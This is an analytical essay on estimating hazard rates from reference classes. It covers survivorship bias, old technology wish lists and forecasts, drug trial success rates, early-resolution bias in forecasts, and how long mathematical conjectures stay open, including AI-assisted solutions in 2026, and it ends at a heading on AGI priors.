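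The 100 imaginary goals from the cure model show how much harm this can do. After 65 years, people have met 38 of them, in an average of 29 years, and 62 are unmet. Of the unmet goals, 42 are possible and 20 are not. The true hazard rate of the possible goals is 1 percent a year.

| Unmet goals that the compiler keeps | Years of trying | Estimated hazard rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 62, including the 20 impossible ones | 5,132 | 0.7% |
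| The 42 that are really possible | 3,832 | 1.0% |
| 21 of those 42, because the rest look hopeless | 2,467 | 1.5% |
| None | 1,102 | 3.4% |

Removing exactly the impossible goals gives the right rate. Removing none of them underestimates the rate by about a quarter, and removing all of them along with half of the possible goals overestimates it by about half. The filter in the last row leaves only successes, which brings back survivorship bias.

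Researchers can filter out failed projects without meaning to. Singh and Way classed Yugoslavia's nuclear work as "exploring" a weapon, not "pursuing" one, although President Tito had ordered a weapons project in 1974. In Hymans's reading, that order clearly met their definition of pursuit, and they seem to have downgraded the project because it failed. He restored it to his list, remarking that its failure was exactly what made it worth studying. He also removed Argentina, which they had counted as pursuing the bomb from 1978 to 1990, because his own research had found that it never had a weapons project. That removal is legitimate under the same rule because it was based on what Argentina's government decided, and not on whether the country ended up with a bomb.

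Expert opinion from before the outcome avoids this circularity but can be wrong. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction the following year, and German chemists found evidence of nuclear fission in 1938. A compiler who relied on Rutherford would have excluded atomic energy twelve years before the first bomb. Sempere mentions a smaller case, in which many people thought digital money needed a central authority to stop users from spending the same coin twice, until Bitcoin solved the problem without one in 2009.

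### When physics settles the question

Sometimes, however, physicists can tell in advance whether a goal is feasible. Perpetual motion violates the laws of thermodynamics, so a compiler can leave out attempts made after those laws were established without knowing how they turned out. Physics can also show that something is possible. After experiments confirmed fission in January 1939, physicists in several countries saw that a chain reaction might be achievable and alerted their governments, three years before the Manhattan Project began. Before anyone built a fusion device or an airplane, the sun was evidence that fusion releases energy, and birds were evidence that something heavier than air can fly.

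Amico and Van Keilegom have this kind of evidence in mind when they remark that researchers can often tell from the context of a study whether a cured group exists. It can justify setting *c* close to zero or close to one for a single goal, whatever share of other goals turned out to be impossible. It is much less informative about goals in between, such as cheap flying cars or a cure for ageing. No law of physics forbids either, but nothing in nature shows that engineers can deliver them at a price people will pay.

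People also abandon goals that are possible. All ten programmes that Hymans dates from 1970 onwards were trying to build something that other countries had already built, and six gave up. A compiler who has good physical grounds for setting *c* to zero still has to estimate an abandonment rate from a list that includes abandoned projects.

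## Can a list be drawn up before the outcomes are known?

A compiler can avoid most survivorship bias by taking a list written at a known past date and following every item on it. The writer could not have left out the failures, because nobody knew yet which items would fail. If the compiler counts each item's years only from the date of the list, as with any late entry, quick successes before that date do not distort the rate.

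A list that includes failures can still give a misleading base rate if it was compiled after the outcomes were known. In 1682 the German chemist Johann Joachim Becher published a book that, according to Keller's *The “New World of Sciences”* (2012), paired 51 projects that looked rational but failed with 51 that looked foolish but succeeded. Half of the projects succeeded only because Becher chose equal numbers of successes and failures after he knew the results.

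A list written before the outcomes are known still reflects its writer's reasons for including each item. Robert Boyle listed what he wished for, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed what they expected, and drug companies register trials of the drugs they have decided to pay for.

### Robert Boyle's wishes

Boyle, a natural philosopher and a founder of Britain's Royal Society, wrote down 24 hopes for science in the 1660s. The full list (Royal Society, 2010) begins with "The Prolongation of Life" and includes the art of flying, a reliable way of finding longitude, malleable glass, the transmutation of metals, drugs that ease pain, and varnishes that release perfume when rubbed. Each entry is a short phrase with no deadline or definition of success.

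When the Royal Society exhibited the manuscript of Robert Boyle's wish list in 2010, its spokesman, Jonathan Ashmore, praised Boyle's "predictions". In the Society's *Robert Boyle's astonishing scientific wishlist* (2010), he names transplants, painkillers, sleeping drugs, flight, longer lives, Kevlar armour, underwater exploration and satellite navigation. He mentions no failures, so his selection has the same survivorship bias as any other list of successes.

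A tally of all 24 items, made at about the time of the exhibition, counted fourteen as met, three as partly met and seven as unmet. The unmet items include malleable glass, a universal solvent, the healing of wounds at a distance and "Attaining Gigantick Dimensions". Nautilus' *Has Science Realized This 350-Year-Old Alchemist Wish List?* (2015) is more generous, accepting tempered glass as close to malleable, and skyscrapers and giant fruit as gigantic dimensions. It also points out that Boyle, an alchemist, probably wanted an elixir of life and not a higher average life expectancy, and that physicists can turn lead into gold but not practically. A strict judge could mark both items unmet.

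If every item had the same constant hazard rate, fourteen successes out of 24 in about 345 years would mean a rate of 0.25 percent a year, or an average wait of 390 years per item. Counting longer life and transmutation as unmet lowers the rate to 0.2 percent. Accepting the two generous readings and all three partial successes raises it to 0.45 percent. The counts depend on judgement and the constant rate is an assumption, but even at the highest of these rates the average wait would be 220 years.

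Boyle's reasons for choosing the items help explain why the rate is so low. According to Ferlier (2018), he copied most of them from the philosopher Francis Bacon's desiderata, or things to be wished for. Bacon died in 1626, so many of the items had already gone unmet for decades, and any easy ones had probably been achieved before Boyle made his list. Keller argues that Boyle's lists "were not predictions". She says he deliberately included things commonly assumed to be impossible, such as malleable glass and perpetual light, because he doubted that anyone knew where the limits lay. She told Nautilus that Boyle believed some of them had existed in the ancient world and been lost. A rate from this list therefore applies to old and outlandish ambitions, some of which may never be met.

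The list also lacks some of the most important inventions of the next two centuries. Hackaday's *A Little Bit Of Science History Repeating Itself* (2023) cites the historian Benjamin Breen's remark that Boyle did not wish for the steam engine or the telegraph. Following a list to the end shows what became of the goals on it, but not of goals its writer never thought of.

Boyle's list became an attraction partly because so much of it came true. A compiler who looks only at celebrated old lists therefore reintroduces survivorship bias through the choice of lists, and would miss lists like the one that Jacques Le Royer, a lawyer in Rouen, published in 1660. It contained eighteen inventions, ranging from squaring the circle to a universal language, which Le Royer said he had already achieved. Henry Oldenburg, who later became the Royal Society's secretary, wrote to Boyle that the man must have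 been raving. Mathematicians proved in 1882 that squaring the circle with ruler and compass is impossible.

### One hundred innovations by the year 2000

In 1967 the futurists Kahn and Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which includes a list of "one hundred technical innovations very likely in the last third of the twentieth ...". Unlike Boyle's wishes, these predictions had a deadline, the end of the century.

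Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, reports that after the deadline had passed, the technologist Richard Albright asked eight experts from industry and universities to judge all 100 forecasts. Each expert worked alone and scored every forecast from 1 to 5: 1 for a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 for a good one that had come true, 3 for "not yet", 4 for wrong, and 5 for so wrong that the expert wondered what the forecasters had been thinking. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average score was 2 or lower, and about 45 of the 100 passed.

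The rule can fail a forecast that most of the panel thought had come true. If five experts gave a forecast a 2 and the other three gave it a 3, the average would be 2.4 and the forecast would fail. A score of 1 also depends on how impressive the forecast was, which has nothing to do with whether the innovation arrived. The experts differed greatly in how many forecasts they thought had come true, and they disagreed most about vague ones, such as "New techniques for keeping physically fit and/or acquiring physical skills".

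A second scorer nevertheless reached a similar result. The futurist Andy Hines, who knew Albright, had found that about 67 percent of his own and his colleagues' forecasts came true. Wondering why the panel's figure was so much lower, he scored the list himself, using a strict standard. He judged that 49 percent had clearly occurred by 2000 and that another 25 percent were close. The table converts the scorers' shares into hazard rates, on the assumption that the rate was constant over the 33 years.

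| Source of the estimate | Share met by 2000 | Hazard rate | Average duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener's apparent expectation | 90–95% | 7–9% a year | 11–14 years |
| Albright's panel | About 45% | 1.8% a year | 55 years |
| Hines, clear successes | 49% | 2.0% a year | 49 years |
| Hines, including near misses | 74% | 4.1% a year | 24 years |

The first row depends on how to read one sentence. Kahn and Wiener wrote that for each innovation "a responsible opinion can be found to argue a great likelihood" of success by 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of these estimates. They might have meant only that most of the items were likely. Muehlhauser thinks they expected 90 to 95 percent to come true, because they added a shorter list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they described as even bets, give or take a factor of five. That range allows probabilities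 up to 83 percent, so the items on the main list had to be more likely than that. On Muehlhauser's reading, Kahn and Wiener overestimated the hazard rate by a factor of four or five.

Muehlhauser also explains that the result is weak evidence about Kahn and Wiener's skill, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same innovations, so we can't know how obvious each one seemed. A base rate, however, requires only the share of listed goals that people met. The panel's figure is good evidence for that share, with a margin of several points for vague wording.

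The rate varies widely by field. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, sorted the innovations into nine fields and found that about 80 percent of those in computers and communication had come true, against 50 percent or less in every other field. The four best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business. The four worst included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining, which the US government was testing at the time. By the same arithmetic as in the table, 80 percent corresponds to a rate of 4.9 percent a year, and 50 percent to 2.1. Albright attributes the difference to the cost of computing, which was already falling steadily in 1967, so that anyone could extend the trend.

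Kahn and Wiener chose each item because some expert thought it very likely. That favours projects that were fashionable in 1967, including a few that governments later dropped, and projects that were close to success. Lasers, for example, had existed since 1960, and the forecast was only that they would have "multiple applications". The main list left out ambitious goals that no expert expected within 33 years, so a rate of 1.8 percent is probably too high for goals that seem remote to experts. It is five to seven times the rate from Boyle's list on the plain tally, depending on whether the partial successes count.

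There are few other usable lists of this kind. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* describes a search for large collections of old forecasts, most of which were too vague to score or gave no degree of confidence. A forecast from 1964 was that "a central data storage facility with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Whether that came true depends on whether "wide access" means thousands of people or billions.

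### Drugs that enter clinical trials

Medicine has a much larger list, and companies add to it every year. Since 2007, US law has required sponsors to register their clinical trials, which makes it harder to hide a failure. A new drug normally goes through a Phase 1 trial for safety, a Phase 2 trial to see whether it works against a particular disease, and a Phase 3 trial in more patients, often against existing treatments, before the company applies for approval.

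Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, analysed 185,994 trials of more than 21,000 compounds from January 2000 to October 2015. They used a commercial database that combines official registers with press releases, financial reports and other sources. A computer program grouped the industry's trials into 41,040 development paths, each one company's attempt to use one drug against one disease. They estimated that 13.8 percent of paths entering Phase 1 end in approval.

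Most failures in drug development go unannounced, because the company just does not start the next trial. Wong and colleagues set time limits to identify them. If a drug's last trial ended and nothing followed within 360 days for Phase 1, 540 days for Phase 2 or 900 days for Phase 3, they recorded the path as terminated. The last limit is long because a company needs about six months to prepare an application, and regulators can take another two years to decide. These limits date every abandoned project by the same rule, and historians of flying cars or fusion have no such rule.

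Wong and colleagues counted paths that had not yet reached their limit as in progress and subtracted them from the total before calculating the success rate. Dropping these censored cases can bias the rate in either direction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 drugs finish Phase 2 in the last year of the data and 30 enter Phase 3 before the data end. The other 70 have not yet gone 540 days without activity, so the rule removes them and the success rate for that year is 30 out of 30. Now suppose that 100 drugs entered Phase 1 four years before the data end, 70 have failed, and 15 of the remaining 30 will eventually win approval. The rule removes those 30, so the rate is zero instead of 15 percent.

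The first error arises because a success shows up at once while a failure takes time to confirm. Wong and colleagues warn that it inflates their figures for 2015. They still report in their abstract that the success rate for cancer drugs rose from 1.7 percent in 2012 to 8.3 percent in 2015, though some of that rise must come from the missing failures. The second error arises because approval takes longer than early failure, and it should lower the rate for the whole period. When they used only trials from 2006 onwards, the overall rate fell by 0.6 percentage points, which fits that explanation and suggests the effect is modest in so large a data set.

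Missing records matter more. Earlier researchers estimated the share of drugs that pass each phase and multiplied the three shares together. That method gives 6.9 percent on the same data, half the 13.8 percent found by following each drug's whole path. If the register contains a drug's Phase 1 and Phase 3 trials but no Phase 2 trial, the older method misses a success, while Wong and colleagues infer that the drug passed Phase 2. The inference is reasonable, but it works only for drugs that reached a later phase. If a drug failed in an unregistered trial, no later record reveals that trial, so 13.8 percent may be somewhat too high.

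An analyst can also keep the unfinished cases and use statistical methods for censored durations. *Factors Affecting Combination Trial Success (FACTS)* did this for 113 early trials of drug combinations, using a 2017 survey of the investigators. Two of the 113 combinations had won approval by then, and the paper estimated that 12.4 percent eventually would. The 95 percent interval is wide, from 0 to 25.5 percent, because almost all the information about the last step comes from a handful of cases. Of the investigators contacted, 39 percent gave valid answers, and those with good news may have been more likely to reply.

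Even the complete register covers only drugs that a company thought worth testing on people. Companies discard most candidates in the laboratory, and those never appear on the list. Wong and colleagues note that people often put the success rate at 1 to 3 percent, and that their own figure is far higher because it starts at Phase 1. A company may also drop a drug that works because the market looks too small, and the register would then show no further trials, just as it would for a drug that did nothing.

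The choice of drugs to compare matters as much as the method. The success rate ranges from 3.4 percent for cancer drugs to 33.4 percent for vaccines against infectious diseases. Counting each drug only once, for its maker's main target disease, raises the overall rate from 13.8 to 21.6 percent.

### Scoring forecasts before they have all resolved

Albright scored Kahn and Wiener's innovations after 2000, when every deadline had passed. A forecaster may not want to wait that long, especially when the technology is changing quickly. But scoring a list early creates an error that the economist Niklas Lehmann named in December 2025.

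Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, distinguishes events with a fixed date, such as elections, from events that can happen at any time, such as earthquakes and technological milestones. A forecast about the second kind is usually about whether the event will happen before a deadline. It can be settled as "yes" as soon as the event happens, but as "no" only at the deadline, so all the forecasts settled before then are ones that came true.

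Suppose that forecasters give each of 100 inventions a 30 percent chance of arriving within ten years, that they are exactly right, and that the hazard rate is constant. After three years, about ten inventions will have arrived. Only those ten forecasts are settled, and all ten came true. If an analyst combines them with 100 older forecasts of 30 percent whose deadlines have passed, 30 of which came true, the observed frequency is 40 out of 110, or 36 percent. The forecasters look too cautious although they made no mistake. For the same reason, the average duration of early successes is too short, however carefully the compiler dates them.

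Lehmann first tested the idea on simulated data. He generated 100,000 random events with random deadlines and an imaginary forecaster who knew the true probability of each. At ten successive dates, he compared the forecasts with how often events had happened. Events had happened more often than forecast at every date except the last, when all the deadlines had passed.

He next examined Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events and build a reputation for accuracy. His data covered all 2,018 yes-or-no questions settled by August 2024, with 435,259 forecasts from 12,795 people. For 35 of the questions, the deadline had not yet passed. One question was whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026, which they did in August 2021. Those 35 were only 1.7 percent of the questions, but including them raised the frequency of "yes" for a given forecast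 by 1.47 percentage points.

The shift had to go in that direction, as Lehmann acknowledges, because a forecast can settle before its deadline only if the event happens, so only the size of the shift is informative. The error is small, at 1.47 points, on a site where most deadlines have passed, and Metaculus already corrects for it in its public record. It would be far larger for a collection of long-range technology forecasts, where most deadlines lie ahead. If the innovations on Kahn and Wiener's list had arrived at a constant rate of 1.8 percent a year, about 28 would have arrived by 1985, and counting only settled forecasts at that point would have given a success rate of 100 percent.

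Lehmann's remedy is to leave out every forecast whose deadline has not passed, including those that have already come true. This discards some correct forecasts, but whether a forecast is included no longer depends on its outcome. Sometimes it leaves nothing to score. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published the chances of large earthquakes in parts of California over 30 years. In 2019 an earthquake of magnitude 7.1 struck near Ridgecrest, in an area where the survey had put the chance of one above 6.7 at less than 10 percent. That looks like a mistake, but a fair test of the whole set has to wait until 2038.

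An analyst who cannot wait could assume that the risk is the same every year. A 10 percent chance over 30 years then becomes about a 4 percent chance by 2019, and the analyst can compare the forecasts for all the areas with what has happened so far. Lehmann would prefer forecasters to give a probability for each year, so that anyone can score the forecasts at any date without that assumption.

He compares his problem with survival analysis, which includes the Kaplan–Meier estimator, but calls them "not quite analogous" for two reasons. Survival analysis usually studies a population, such as patients or machine parts, whereas the events on a forecasting site are unrelated. Cases in survival analysis can also be censored for many reasons, such as a patient missing an appointment, whereas a forecast is censored only because nobody knows the outcome yet. He classes the bias as a form of survivorship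 bias.

The first reason is the stronger one. The fall of Kabul and the protection of the grey wolf are both among the 35 questions, and a common hazard rate for them would be meaningless. Lehmann does not need one, because he wants to know whether each forecast deserved its probability. Someone compiling a reference class of technologies does want a common rate, so the usual methods apply, as long as the compiler can see the open questions as well as the settled ones. The second reason makes Lehmann's problem easier than the medical one, because the end of observation is unrelated to an event's prospects. His preferred solution, a probability for each year, contains the same information as a survival function.

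A list of technologies drawn up on a known date is of limited use while it is recent. Davidson's class of technologies that people were attempting in 2020 has had only six years to produce results, so nearly all its evidence comes from technologies that have not yet been achieved.

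## How long do mathematical conjectures stay open?

A conjecture is a mathematical statement that someone thinks is true but nobody has proved. Conjectures are easier to track than technologies because most have a known date of origin and end with a proof or a disproof. Mathematicians can disprove a false conjecture, whereas inventors trying to build a perpetual motion machine could only keep failing. Mathematicians also seldom abandon famous conjectures for good, so most of the unresolved ones are right-censored.

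### The AI Impacts study

In 2014 researchers at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, collected conjectures from Wikipedia and recorded when each was posed and, if settled, when. They updated the list in 2020 and applied the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which takes into account how long the open conjectures had already lasted. Bergal reports that an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fits the result closely.

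The curve's constant hazard rate is ln 2/117, or 0.59 percent a year. That is about 1/170, the figure Davidson uses in his work on AGI. At this rate, conjectures stay open for 169 years on average. After a century 55 percent are still open, and after two centuries 31 percent are.

Bergal gives no margin of error and does not state in the text how many conjectures the curve represents. The fitting method also gives a few very old conjectures a lot of influence. The researchers used a spreadsheet function that fits a straight line to the logarithms of the survival function, so a drop from 4 to 2 percent of conjectures still open counts as much as a drop from 80 to 40. Bergal warns that the last hundred years of the curve rest on few data points. The researchers left out the final point, at 750 years, because the curve reaches zero there and zero has no logarithm. This probably matters little,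 since the fitted curve is down to about 1 percent by then.

A bigger worry is that the 2020 update may have missed some solved conjectures, in which case the true rate is higher than 0.59 percent. Nuño Sempere found no conjecture in the data marked as solved between 2014 and 2020, which he thought odd. If the list had 84 open conjectures, as a similar one did in 2012, we would expect three solutions in those six years at the fitted rate, with only a 5 percent chance of none.

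### An earlier estimate from 144 conjectures

In December 2010 Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland estimated in *New Scientist* that someone had about an even chance of settling P versus NP by 2024. P versus NP is the question of whether a computer that can quickly check an answer can always quickly find one. Arbesman and Courtland based the estimate on 18 solved problems, and a reader objected online that this sample left out all unsolved problems.

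*On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2012) replaces the 18 problems with 144 conjectures from Wikipedia, 60 of them solved and 84 open. It estimates a hazard rate of 1 percent a year, which implies an average of 100 years to a proof.

A short calculation comes close to Hisano and Sornette's figure. They found that the number of new conjectures had grown by about 2 percent a year. If the hazard rate is constant and this growth has gone on for long enough, the total number of solved conjectures also grows by 2 percent a year. The number solved each year is then 2 percent of all those solved so far. It also equals the hazard rate times the number still open, so the hazard rate is 2 percent times the ratio of solved to open. Hisano and Sornette left out durations under 20 years because they suspected that many such cases were missing, which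 left 42 solved and 80 open. That gives 0.02 × 42/80, or 1.05 percent. They got their own figure by simulating lists of conjectures and choosing the rate that best matched the real one. Three more complicated patterns of durations fitted about as well, and they kept the constant rate because it was the simplest.

They then returned to P versus NP, which is still open, and put the chance of a solution by 2024 at 41 percent. That figure follows from a rate of 1 percent a year over the 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem, to 2024. But by 2012 the problem had been open for four decades, and at the same rate the chance of a solution in the remaining twelve years was only about 11 percent.

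The two estimates, 0.59 percent and 1 percent, come from the same encyclopedia and differ by a factor of 1.7. By Rocke's rule, the typical error with 42 solutions is about 15 percent, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Different treatment of short durations and of the oldest conjectures probably accounts for much of it. The lower estimate, 1/170, is therefore one defensible figure among several.

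### Which way the biases push

Bergal lists three ways in which conjectures that people remember may differ from conjectures in general.

Old conjectures are perhaps more likely to be remembered if someone solved them. A statement from 1750 that became a theorem is in the textbooks, while one that nobody could settle may have been forgotten. The list would then be missing some conjectures that have been open for a long time and still are, which would make the estimated half-life too short.

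People also probably remember very recent solutions better than older ones. Bergal points out that this biases the estimate only because mathematicians pose conjectures at a different rate now than in the past. If they posed the same number each year, recent solutions would take 169 years on average at a solution rate of 0.59 percent a year, the same as conjectures in general, so counting extra ones would not change the estimate. When the number posed each year grows, recent solutions are mostly of young problems. At Hisano and Sornette's rates of 1 percent for solutions and 2 percent for growth, they would take 33 years on average instead of 100. Sixty solutions at 1 percent a year imply about 6,000 years of trying, so adding 20 that took 33 years each would raise the estimate to 80/6,660, or 1.2 percent. This bias also makes the estimated half-life too short.

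The third bias is the left truncation described earlier. Notable conjectures tend to be unusually hard, so the estimated half-life is too long. Hisano and Sornette found signs of this bias in their data, which fit their model much better when they excluded durations under 20 years.

Nobody has measured the three biases, so their net effect is unknown. The third is probably the largest for conjectures in general, because mathematicians answer most of their questions quickly and without publicity. But a forecaster asking about famous, hard problems may not need to correct for it, since those are the problems on the list. Bergal limits the main finding to conjectures that people remember as notable.

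### Four famous problems settled in 2026

AI systems settled several famous problems in 2026, so the constant rate can be tested on years that neither study covered. For each problem, the table gives the probability, under the fitted curve, that a conjecture would stay open at least that long.

| Problem | Posed | Settled | Years open | Chance of staying open that long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | November 2026 | 167 | 37% |
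| Jacobian conjecture | 1939 | July 2026 | 87 | 60% |
| Smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture | 1982 | December 2026 | 44 | 77% |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | 1999 | October 2026 | 27 | 85% |

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859 (Yates, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, 2026). It sets a tight limit on how far the number of primes below a given number can stray from a simple approximation. On 20 November 2026, 167 years later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved it. Instead of a conventional paper, he released 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs,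 and the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed it (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026).

Ott-Heinrich Keller posed the Jacobian conjecture in 1939. It concerns maps that move every point of a space according to polynomial formulas. Keller conjectured that if such a map stretches volume by the same nonzero factor everywhere, another polynomial map must reverse it. According to 观察者网's *87年的数学猜想被AI轻松推翻，意味着什么* (2026), the mathematician Akhil Mathew asked Alpöge on 19 July whether a counterexample existed. Alpöge passed the question to Claude Fable, and announced the answer the next day. The model had found a map from three-dimensional space to itself that sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to these three coordinates:

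- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The map's stretching factor is −2 everywhere, and the minus sign means that the map also flips the space over. But the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all land on (−1/4, 0, 0), so the map has no inverse. Anyone can check this with school algebra. The two-dimensional case is still open, so a strict compiler might record the conjecture as only partly settled.

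In the 3-SAT puzzle, a solver has a set of switches and a list of rules, each of which names three switches and a position for each. The solver has to find a setting in which every rule gets at least one of its three positions. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the time needed must grow exponentially with the number of switches (许, *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, 2026). OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026, and a separate one followed a day later in Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). OpenAI's algorithm does not make the puzzle easier in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2 to the power 131,071 switches and rules, which is far more than any computer could store. Someone who had defined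 success as a usable faster method would therefore still not count OpenAI's result as a success.

The smooth Poincaré conjecture held that any smooth four-dimensional space with the overall shape of a sphere is the ordinary sphere, even when smoothness counts. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) describes six OpenAI papers dated 4 December and a Lean proof of one counterexample, which is enough to refute the conjecture. The conjecture's start date is a matter of judgement. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026) dates Michael Freedman's proof of the version without smoothness to 1982, which left only the smooth version open. Counting from Henri Poincaré's original 1904 question would give 122 years and a 49 percent chance.

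None of these durations is surprising. A problem had a 37 percent chance of staying open at least as long as the Riemann hypothesis did, and the chances for the other three durations are higher. However, four such problems being resolved between July and December of one year would not be expected from the fitted curve.

### More solutions than the old rate predicts

We cannot measure the excess from the four problems, since they are in the table only because someone settled them. A fair test needs a list made before its problems were settled. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven problems. Grigori Perelman solved one, the three-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, in 2002–2003. The other six were open at the start of 2026, and two were solved during the year, the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations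 of fluid flow. OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September, and Williams reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger one in November.

| Period | Years of trying on the seven problems | Solved | Hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 to 2025 | 153 | 1 | 0.65% a year |
| 2026 | 6 | 2 | 33% a year |

The rate up to 2025 is close to the AI Impacts figure, although one success is too few to confirm it. At 0.59 percent a year, six open problems should produce a solution about once in 28 years, and the chance of two or more in a single year is about 1 in 2,000. The new rate is very uncertain, with an approximate 95 percent interval of 4 to 78 percent, but even the lower end is about seven times the old rate.

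To test whether Laplace's rule of succession works in practice, Sempere (2022), in *Math conjectures and their probabilities of survival*, took open problems from a longer list, Wikipedia's as of 1 November 2022. *Measure is unceasing* (2023), his account of the experiment, gives the total as 206. In its usual form, Laplace's rule gives a problem that has been open for *n* years a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of being solved in the next year. A 27-year-old problem gets 1/29, or 3.4 percent, and the chance falls to the AI Impacts rate only after about 167 years.

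| Years after November 2022 | Expected solutions at 0.59% a year | Expected solutions at 1% a year | Sempere's 90% range from Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 6 to 16 |
| 5 | 6 | 10 | 11 to 24 |
| 10 | 12 | 20 | 23 to 40 |

Mathematicians and AI systems settled at least fourteen well-known problems in 2026. These include the four in the first table, Navier–Stokes, the invariant subspace problem, Sendov's conjecture, Crouzeix's conjecture and whether the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure. At the AI Impacts rate, 1.2 of 206 open problems would be solved each year.

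Comparing fourteen with 1.2 overstates the contrast, because some of the fourteen may not have been among Sempere's 206. He dropped problems that lacked a full page or a date he could trace, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis belongs to computer science. If only six were on his list, the chance of six or more in one year at the AI Impacts rate would be about 0.15 percent. Laplace's rule predicted between three and four a year, so six would be unremarkable under that rule. This list therefore rules out the 117-year half-life as a guide to 2026. Whether it also rules out Laplace's rule depends on how many of the fourteen were among the 206, which somebody would have to check problem by problem. Sempere planned to count the solved problems on his list after three, five and ten years.

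### When the calendar matters more than age

These calculations assume that each problem's chance of being solved is independent of the others. That was false in 2026, when a few companies applied similar systems to many problems at once. A conjecture's hazard rate can depend on the calendar year as well as its age, because a new tool becomes available for all open problems in the same year, whether they are 27 or 167 years old.

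Critics of the 2010 estimate had already raised this point in a reply in *New Scientist* in February 2011, which Hisano and Sornette describe. They argued that a single distribution of durations makes sense only if the underlying process stays the same, whereas the number of mathematicians had grown and computers and the internet had improved their methods. Yet a constant rate fitted the AI Impacts data well. One reason may be that the number of conjectures grew along with the number of mathematicians. Hisano and Sornette found that new conjectures increased at about the same pace as the world's population, which they used as a proxy for the number of mathematicians. If both grow together, the effort available for each conjecture stays roughly level, and its hazard rate might too. AI, however, added a great deal of effort without a matching supply of new famous problems.

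A Kaplan–Meier curve can hide such a change in the solution rate because it arranges cases by age. The four problems in the first table would appear as separate small drops at 27, 44, 87 and 167 years, and the curve would look as smooth as before. An average over the whole history can also hide the change. Suppose mathematicians produced 60 solutions in 6,000 years of trying, a rate of 1 percent, and then solved 4 of 84 open conjectures in one more year. The rate in that year is almost 5 percent, but the overall estimate rises only to 64/6,084, or 1.05 percent. Dividing the years of trying by calendar period, as in the table of Clay problems, and comparing the rates would show the change.

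For a forecast, the choice of period matters more than the choice between the two older studies. An open conjecture has a 6 percent chance of being solved within ten years at the AI Impacts rate and a 10 percent chance at Hisano and Sornette's. At an assumed rate of 5 percent a year, close to the one in the last example, the chance is 39 percent.

New tools raised the rate in at least two ways. Mathematicians already had the theory needed for the Jacobian counterexample in 1939, but nobody had searched for one successfully. OpenAI's disproof of the smooth Poincaré conjecture depended partly on recent mathematics. Morrison (2026) explains in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* that one of OpenAI's two proofs uses "lasagna modules", which Morrison developed with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich in work that appeared in 2022. Nobody could have taken that route in 1990, so a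 forecaster can learn little from the problem's first decades about its chances in 2026. The Lean proof covers the other route, which uses monopoles.

The rate for 2027 is harder to predict. Better models should raise it. But the problems solved in 2026 were presumably the ones best suited to current systems, and the remaining ones will be harder for those systems, which should lower the rate. One year of data is not enough to separate the two effects.

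### Failed attempts by AI

Companies announce the problems their models solve but seldom list the failures. *OpenAI Says Exponential Time Hypothesis Falls to 377 Math Results* (Hunt, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 377 results along with the refutation of the hypothesis, but we cannot tell from that count how many problems the models attempted.

Omitting unreported failures does not bias a rate per calendar year on a fixed list. If a model spent a week on the Hodge conjecture, one of the remaining Clay problems, and got nowhere, the problem is still open and the year still counts as a year without success. The omission does bias an estimate of the chance of success per attempt, because reported attempts are mostly the ones that worked. Estimating that chance from announcements would repeat the mistake of using only the 18 solved problems.

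The number of problems attempted also affects what to expect next. Suppose, for illustration, that all fourteen solved problems came from a list of 206. If the models of 2026 had already tried every problem on it, they would have failed on the other 192, and further solutions would depend mainly on better models. If they had tried only 30, they would not yet have seriously attempted the other 176, and the rate of solutions could stay high or rise even if the models did not improve.

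## How does the correction change the prior for AGI?

In 2021 Davidson used the history of ambitious technologies to set a prior for AGI. His main list of past achievements contained only successes, and he allowed for the missing failures with a rough guess. If nobody has built AGI by the end of 2026, applying his method to that list without that allowance gives a 6.5 percent chance of AGI in the following ten years. Adding one unmet goal for every success lowers the chance to 4.4 percent, and adding three lowers it to 2.6 percent.

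### How the model works

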